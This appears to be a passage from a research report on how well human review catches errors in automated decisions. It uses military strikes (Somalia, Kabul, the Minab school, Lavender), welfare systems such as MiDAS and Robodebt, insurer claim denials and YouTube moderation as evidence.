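Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* compares the two kinds of figure. It grades each report of civilian harm as "confirmed" if a force has accepted responsibility, "fair" if at least two credible sources reported the harm and the force was probably active nearby, "weak" if there is only one source, and "contested" if there are competing claims of responsibility. Airwars makes a similar comparison for the war against the Islamic State group. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International interviewed survivors of five strikes in another part of Somalia.

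| Strikes | Civilian deaths the attacking force accepted | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| US forces in Somalia since 2007 | 5 | 91–167 (Airwars, "confirmed" and "fair" reports only) |
| Coalition against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | 1,417 | At least 8,300 (Airwars) |
| Five strikes in Lower Shabelle, Somalia | 0 | 14 (Amnesty International) |

*The Uncounted* (2017), by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal in The New York Times Magazine, is the most direct check on an official count. Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and interviewed survivors and neighbours. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157, a rate 31 times lower. The sites came from a few districts and were not a random sample of the whole war, so the factor of 31 may not hold elsewhere,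 but it is too large for a sampling problem to explain easily.

Official counts are low partly because the attacking force relies on its own records and video of the strike. If analysts mistake a family's house for a militants' meeting place, the file describes a meeting place and the aerial video shows a building collapsing. An officer who later checks an allegation of civilian deaths against this evidence may find nothing to support it, because the file repeats the analysts' mistake. Looser approval rules can make the undercount worse. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that relaxed targeting standards might lead the military to count more of the civilians it kills as combatants.

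Independent counts also have flaws. Local reports can overstate deaths or repeat one another, armed groups have reasons to describe their dead fighters as civilians, and it can be hard to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike. The minimum Somali counts for the two years before and after Maven add up to 104, more than the minimum of 91 "confirmed" and "fair" deaths that Airwars gave for the whole period since 2007. The newer analysis must therefore include some reports with weaker grades or draw on later revisions.

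The gap between official counts and outside estimates varies too much to correct the official counts by a fixed factor. According to Airwars, American officials have accepted only 3% of the lowest estimates of harm to civilians in the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, but more than a third of the alleged casualties in the battle of Mosul in Iraq. Official acceptance can also come late and all at once. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report, required by Congress, in which the Pentagon accepted killing that many civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025. Airwars had already documented the Yemen campaign strike by strike.

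US Africa Command has announced at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in 2026, a record, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Anyone judging these strikes by their outcomes would now have to rely almost entirely on outside reports.

### The Somalia strike of April 2018

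On 1 April 2018, an American drone attacked a pickup truck near El Buur in central Somalia and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. Africa Command first reported that no civilians had died and admitted a year later that a woman and child had. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's inquiry and published it with an investigation by Nick Turse. The inquiry found that personnel had followed standard operating procedures.

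The people who approved the strike had spent months developing the target, but they knew very little about who was in the truck. Turse reports that they disagreed about how many passengers it held and mistook the woman and child for an adult man. Luul's brother Qasim had driven past the truck shortly before and seen her in the passenger seat with Mariam on her lap. The people who approved the strike could have waited, or followed the truck until the passengers got out.

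They also had a second chance to recognise who was there. Qasim heard two explosions and, after a pause, a third. According to Turse, mother and daughter survived the first missile and were killed by a later one as they fled. Months of preparation did not help then, because the decision depended on recognising two people on a screen within seconds.

The finding that personnel followed procedures is consistent with the finding that two civilians died, because even a good procedure will sometimes lead to a bad result. One case can't show how often this procedure did. But if the staff did everything the rules required, the same mistake could happen again under those rules, and an inquiry that looked only for breaches had no reason to recommend changing them.

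### Kabul, August 2021

The Kabul strike shows that reviewers can watch a target for hours and still misunderstand it. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American forces were looking for a white Toyota that they expected to carry a second bomb. They followed a car driven by Zemari Ahmadi for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it in the courtyard of his home. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Ahmadi was the aid worker for an American charity whom Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, mention among the dead.

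The team had plenty of video but misread it. Ahmadi ran errands for his employer and loaded containers of water into the car. The team mistook the containers for explosives and thought each new stop fit a bomber's route. The general in charge later said that the strike had needed only "reasonable certainty", a weaker test than near certainty. The decision to fire came quickly once the car had parked. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the Air Force inspector general's review, found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but the child was easy to miss in real time and nobody stopped the strike.

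Said's review found no violation of law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and poor communication, and recommended giving somebody in the room the task of challenging the team's assumptions. Unlike the approver, who judges whether the evidence is good enough, this person would look for an innocent explanation of it, which in this case was a man delivering water. The Pentagon punished nobody. It maintained that it had hit an Islamic State bomber until 17 September, when it admitted the mistake, a week after The New York Times published its own reconstruction.

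The military carried out the strike without Maven. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team argued the ten people would have lived if Google's withdrawal from the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better software might have detected the child, but it would have been less likely to correct the main mistake, because the strike team had seen the containers clearly enough and was wrong about what was in them. Just Security describes a similar strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023. An Israeli missile hit a car that a family had loaded with what turned out to be jugs of water, killing a grandmother and three of her granddaughters. It is not known whether AI played a part.

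### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026) records at least 157 deaths and 95 people wounded, and early reports gave 175 dead.

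The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March military investigators had preliminarily found that the US was responsible and had probably used outdated targeting data. The Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months when Bloomberg reported in October that officials would withhold the results until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November. The available information comes from journalists and unnamed officials, and the full report could change parts of it.

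The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's target database still listed it as part of the compound. By 2017, it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation published in September, describes a 2018 satellite image that showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the target database. The Decoder reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

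Better information was easy to find. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had its own website and had been visible online for years. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams worked at once and analysts had prepared much of the target list in advance. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

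Commanders could have removed the school from the target list or requested the optional vetting, though it is unclear whether anyone did request it. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets was outdated. If this is right, the commanders had a reason to pause and the power to do so.

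Journalists' accounts seem to differ on whether AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed humans, because people had compiled the target list and missed the changes in the satellite images. Albergotti adds that AI was unlikely to make this error, since it could have compared more images or searched the internet. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found an overreliance on AI, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

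Both accounts can be true because they explain different parts of the failure. People put the compound on the list and failed to update it. Maven then helped other people work through the list so quickly that they had less chance of noticing the error. Albergotti is right that software could have found the school, but the software in use did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

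Reviewers might not have saved the school by spending more time on the same database entry and old images. They would have needed new information, such as a recent image or the school's website. A specialist in civilian harm might well have looked for that, so the staff cuts are at least as plausible a cause as the software. Lawfare similarly attributes the fault to the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not to the presence of AI.

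Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also uses more public information and checks planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still can't correct the authoritative database, and some officials still worry about outdated entries. Nobody has published a test of whether reviewers now catch more mistakes. Central Command could run one by adding outdated files on known schools to a practice list and counting how many its staff remove.

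Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest danger is failing to check the result afterwards, not whether a person or a machine decides. After the Minab strike, this check was slow. An official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school's site, yet President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed its intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime. The State Department said the UN report was not credible.

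### Israel's Lavender system

The reviewers in Minab had to judge a building, but Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that Israeli officers reviewing targets in Gaza had to judge whether a machine had correctly identified a person as a militant. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that the system, called Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers said the army had approved using Lavender this way after checking a sample and finding that the system was right about 90% of the time.

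If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no real connection to an armed group. Checking a target's sex would identify the women listed by mistake but almost none of the men.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army has published no records that would settle the matter. The most useful records would show how many suggested targets analysts rejected, why they rejected them, and how long they spent on each suggested target.

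## Records and inquiries from welfare and health benefit systems

Welfare agencies and health insurers keep a file on every decision, which lets someone later check whether it was right. They seldom check until a scandal, a lawsuit or an auditor forces them to, so most of the well-documented systems are ones that failed. These records are a poor guide to how often approval steps work in general, but they show in unusual detail what reviewers knew, how long they took and what happened to people when a review went wrong.

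### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment insurance claims. In many cases, the system decided by itself that a claimant had committed fraud and set the penalty, while in others it opened the case and referred it to an investigator. The state later re-examined both groups of cases, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

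| | Findings by computer alone | Findings referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The higher error rate often quoted for the computer, 93%, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. A reversal cancelled the accusation and the penalty, but it did not mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency said that most of the people whose cases were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat.

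The figures don't show that the investigators cut the error rate by about half, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. Suppose that of every 100 cases sent to investigators, 85 were false accusations and 15 were real fraud. To bring the false share of the remaining findings down to 44%, the investigators must have cleared about 73 of the 85, or 86%. But suppose the system sent investigators the cases with the strongest evidence, and only 44% of those were false to begin with. In that case, the investigators may not have caught any false accusations. The published figures fit either possibility, because they cover only people who received a penalty, not suspects the investigators cleared.

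The agency's rules also caused many of the investigators' errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals among the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement to the agency's practice of spreading a claimant's wages evenly over a three-month period. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks of the claim. An investigator who correctly applied this method, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, would have confirmed the computer's mistake.

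In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. This supports the theoretical point that contacting the claimant can do more than reviewing the same file again. But the agency reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week records, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have committed fraud, so the 44% figure measures how many findings the agency could not support and perhaps overestimates how many were false.

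Even a successful defence against a fraud accusation took a long time. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who received part-time pay every two weeks and reported half of it for each week. Her employer reported what she had earned in each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear herself, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain its fraud accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

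Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings in Michigan. This ended purely automatic accusations, but claimants could still face delays. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that about 800,000 fraud investigations were open in December 2022, after the surge of claims during the pandemic, and that the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest claimants among them also went without the money while they waited, and an error rate based on final decisions would not include that harm.

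### Robodebt

Australia largely abandoned a process in which staff checked each suspected overpayment. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated what followed, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of the commission's findings.

Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department needed evidence beyond the mismatch before it claimed a debt.

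Robodebt, which began with trials in 2015 and moved online in 2016, treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. Recipients received a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, couldn't produce other evidence or confirmed the total, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often a whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded repayment of the difference.

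Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly declares that she has no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averaging spreads evenly as A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$2,600 and may add a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight so that people could get help when they had little or no income. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

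These mistakes were hard for recipients to correct. They might need payslips from five years earlier, but the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also sent many letters to old addresses. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. It was then sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files that officers had previously reviewed in a year.

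The absence of staff explains only part of the failure. In one of the first versions of the scheme, which Services Australia, the department's successor, calls the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", staff handled the cases, but they too relied on the tax office data if a recipient didn't respond. Having an official handle each case again would have changed little if the official had to apply the same rule. The earlier officers protected people because they asked employers what a recipient had earned and when.

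The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before a court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion of debts. These totals measure unlawful debts and probably include some money that people did owe, because the government refunded any debt that rested even partly on averaging. They also don't capture all the harm. In the Commission's words, people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Families received demands at Christmas, some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and the press reported a young man's suicide.

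In its two recommendations on automation, the Commission calls for a clear route to review, plain explanations, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit automated systems for fairness and their effect on users. Neither recommendation requires a human to approve every decision. The Commission also recommends that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs a program. The report says that a trustworthy system must be designed "with human agency at its centre", as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* notes, but that phrase does not specify where in the process people should be involved.

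### Flagged families in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to decide which childcare benefit claims to examine for fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a civil servant had to review each person the model flagged, but received no information about why the score was high. The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

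An official could have discounted a family's high score if they knew that nationality had raised it. If they saw only the score, they might reasonably suppose that the computer had found something suspicious, and look for it. A long enough search will turn up a missing receipt or an inconsistent date in almost any file.

Amnesty also reports that the model adapted with experience, which created a discriminatory loop. Human review can contribute to such a loop if officials examine flagged families more closely than others. They will then find more faults among the flagged families, and a model that learns from those findings will flag more families like them.

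The parents knew as little as the officials. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority asked them for further evidence of their entitlement but refused to say which information it considered wrong or missing. Parents therefore couldn't tell which documents to send. Tens of thousands of parents and carers faced false accusations of fraud. Some developed mental health problems, and the strain led some to divorce.

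The officials' review evidently failed to protect these families, though judging how badly would require knowing how many flagged families the officials cleared. The Dutch process looked much safer than Robodebt on paper because a person examined each flagged case, but that person could not check why the computer had flagged a family or tell the family what it had to answer.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

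Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks had an explicit power to disagree with the result. According to GISWatch, the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose the profile. Although the questions sounded open, clerks had to choose each answer from a fixed list, such as the 22 permitted answers to a question about the main obstacle to returning to work. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave access to the least help.

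Clerks could change the computer's result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Such rare changes wouldn't be a problem if the system were accurate, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that it should change. Clerks who distrusted the system probably had some other reason for rarely overruling it, such as lack of time or fear of having to justify the change to a supervisor. This inference is plausible but not certain, because the views on usefulness came from offices, while individual clerks decided whether to overrule the system.

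The system mainly disadvantaged people who already had difficulty finding work. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be in the third profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they also had no right to appeal against their profile. The clerk was therefore their main chance of a correction. The system ended after Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it, mainly on the grounds that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use.

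### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures by testing its system before relying on it. The algorithm, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to identify applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. A city employee would then check each flagged application. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city would decide after a pilot "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens", which is close to judging the system by its outcomes for the people affected.

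The city found bias in its first tests and revised the algorithm. It then ran a pilot with live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on how it treated real applicants. In an investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished, they reported that the city had followed recommended practice and invested a great deal of time and money, but that the system was still neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

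The employee who checked each flagged application could not easily have discovered the bias against women, because it shows only across many applications. The pilot protected future applicants by giving the city a reason to drop the system. Applicants may still be treated unfairly, because the employees who choose cases without an algorithm may also be biased. In May 2026, a Dutch commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

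### Doctors who signed denials in batches

In many American states, a health insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds only after a doctor employed by the insurer has reviewed it. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents and interviews with former staff that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, electronically signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. An algorithm called PXDX selected the claims by comparing each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went into a batch for denial.

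Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Every month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

The time saved made claims for cheap tests worth denying. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor examining the case, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had made more sense to pay for cheap tests. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. Requiring a real medical review would have protected these patients even if the doctors had been no good at spotting errors, because the review would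 have cost more than the test. Batch approval removed this role of human review, which Crootof and colleagues call friction.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the patients. His physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer outside the company decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently read the records and still reached an unreasonable decision, so giving reviewers more time does not always prevent bad decisions.

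Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests, that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. A review after treatment cannot prevent that treatment, but patients who expect to pay for a test themselves may decline it next time.

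The courts have not yet decided whether the process was lawful. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit against Cigna proceed in March 2025, citing the company's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, shows that they were still taking evidence from witnesses.

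In a similar case, plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to deny care, although its policies promised that physicians and clinical staff would decide. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool in connection with stays in skilled nursing facilities. Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, says that the tool does not make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) required the company to disclose how the tool works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and to provide documents on the evaluation and pay of the staff who made recommendations. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found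 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing doesn't prove that the tool caused the denials. The internal documents could also show whether physicians were free to disagree with the tool, which can't be determined from the denial rate. The case had not reached trial as of September 2026.

### Errors made and errors appealed

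Insurers and agencies often respond to such criticism by saying that people can appeal. The best figures on how well appeals work come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose over the government's own health insurance. Most of these plans require *prior authorisation* for expensive care, meaning the insurer must approve the care before the patient receives it.

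Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures don't separate denials that a person examined carefully from those a person merely signed, so they measure the errors left by the first stage as a whole.

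By these numbers, appeals corrected about 380,000 denials. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. Nobody knows how many of those were wrong, and the share of errors that appeals corrected depends heavily on that number.

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials left in place | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 363,000 | 51% |
| 25% | 907,000 | 30% |
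| 50% | 1.8 million | 17% |
| 80.7%, as among appealed denials | 2.9 million | 11.5% |

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the last row is likely too pessimistic. But appeals correct most of the errors only if fewer than about one in ten of the unappealed denials were wrong. That would be surprising, because four in five of the appealed denials were overturned, which suggests that many of the unappealed ones were wrong too.

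The calculation counts every overturned denial as an original error, which isn't quite right. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. In that case the insurer's first decision was defensible, though the patient still waited for care. A high overturn rate can also reflect a careful appeal stage. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically examines any denial that the insurer upholds, which gives the insurer a reason to look closely. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, which has no such automatic check. The lower figure might mean that the marketplace insurers make better first decisions, or that they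 are less willing to admit bad ones.

The pattern is more extreme for patients who need to move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general, examines 19 Medicare Advantage organisations' decisions from June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those, so about 17 of every 100 denials were reversed and 82 were not appealed. The insurers overturned 97% of the appealed denials by naviHealth, which handled half of all requests.

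Appeals were less successful for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. The American Hospital Association reports from a companion study that insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. So the 95% figure shouldn't be applied to health insurance in general.

Michigan is a rare case in which the state later reviewed decisions that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. The state reviewed the other 62,784 and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. Most people accused of fraud in that period didn't appeal, even though they also faced a penalty. A patient with a $350 bill has even less reason to appeal, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

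An organisation can also lose many appeals without changing its rules. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some Robodebt debts, ruling that averaging income could not prove what someone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. Appeals would have protected far more people if the department had treated each successful one as evidence about every debt calculated the same way.

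### What separated the cases

No two of these systems differed in only one respect, so the records can't show exactly how much each condition matters. But a formal power to change the result does little by itself, because Polish clerks and Cigna's doctors both had it and seldom used it. Before Robodebt, Australian officers had the more useful power to demand new evidence from an employer. Similarly, child-protection screeners in Allegheny County could hear the caller and look beyond a faulty score, whereas the Dutch officials had only a file and an unexplained suspicion.

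Reviewers need time to obtain new evidence, and an organisation that counts on savings from automation has a strong reason not to allow that time. Robodebt's projected savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, and Cigna's depended on making it cheaper to deny a bill than to pay it. Investigating each case would have defeated the purpose of either scheme, and Cigna's monthly scorecards would have shown which reviewers were slowing it down. A workload target is therefore a better early warning than a written policy on human oversight, because a target of thousands of cases a day rules out a real review even if the policy requires one.

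The burden of proof determines the outcome when neither the reviewer nor the affected person finds more evidence. This is common because many people never receive the letter, don't understand it or no longer have the documents. In Australia, an unexplained mismatch used to lead to a question for the employer, but under Robodebt it led to a debt. Michigan moved in the opposite direction. Its agency had once treated averaged wages as enough for a finding of fraud, but in the 2017 review it required weekly records and dropped the accusation when an employer failed to send them.

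## Appeal and error records from content moderation

Social media platforms decide far more cases than any welfare agency, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish regular figures on how they decide them. Most of these figures come from the platforms themselves or from people who chose to complain, so they need careful reading.

### The path of a post

Software scans new posts and estimates how likely each one is to break the platform's rules. The platform can let the software remove a suspicious post automatically or send the post to a human reviewer. Users can also report posts. YouTube says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it normally sends the videos its software flags to reviewers, who find that millions of them each quarter break no rule.

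Someone whose post is removed can appeal to the platform, and in the EU staff must supervise the decision on that appeal. The user can then go to an outside dispute body. At one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, the user fills in a free online form, and staff check that the dispute is within the Centre's remit and ask the platform for the post, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Experts then judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't supply the post within 30 days, the Centre can rule in the user's favour by default. A decision takes 65 days on average, and the platform doesn't have to follow it.

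Suppose someone posts a video that appears to threaten a neighbour. Removing it wrongs the poster and deprives the audience if it was a harmless joke, while leaving it up wrongs the neighbour if the threat was real. A reviewer who must approve each removal can prevent only the first mistake, because that reviewer never sees threats the moderation software missed. Waiting for approval also keeps real threats online longer. The neighbour depends more on whoever reads reports from users.

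### YouTube without its reviewers

When the pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home in 2020, the company let its software remove much more by itself instead of limiting removals to what its remaining reviewers could check. It accepted that this would take down some harmless videos. April to June was the first full quarter under this arrangement. The removal counts below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeals from MyJoyOnline and the reinstatements from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

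| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The reinstatement rate doubled, whether measured against appeals or removals. But the two measures lead to very different estimates of how often YouTube was wrong. If the appealed videos were typical of all removed videos, YouTube wrongly removed about 5.6 million videos in the second quarter. If everyone whose video was wrongly removed appealed and won, it wrongly removed 161,000. The true number is probably between these, and the published figures don't narrow the range.

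The doubling also doesn't isolate the effect of human review, because YouTube changed its threshold at the same time. It accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Reviewers applying the same looser standard would have made some of the extra mistakes too. YouTube's software had also been finding videos for people to check, so it could flag many harmless ones, which reviewers would then clear. A company planning to work without reviewers might have tuned the software differently.

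YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, penalties that can lead to a user losing their channel, for videos removed without human review. This gave posters less reason to appeal, which may explain why appeals stayed at about 3% of removals even though removals had become less accurate.

Even so, the episode is fairly good evidence that reviewers had been protecting people who post. The company said its systems were in some cases less accurate than people, and the fact that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter also suggests this. In September 2020, YouTube decided to return to more human review, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), which cites the Financial Times.

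The effects on viewers and on the people harmed by videos are much harder to determine. Of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter, 44% came down before anyone had watched them and over 70% before they had ten views, the Taiwan FactCheck Center also reports. Early removal protects viewers if the video is harmful. But the appeal figures don't include harmful videos that YouTube left up, either before or after the change. If YouTube had instead removed only the videos people could check, appeals and reinstatements would probably have fallen while more harmful videos stayed online, and an evaluator who looked only at appeals would have preferred that result.

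### What platforms report in Europe

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content.

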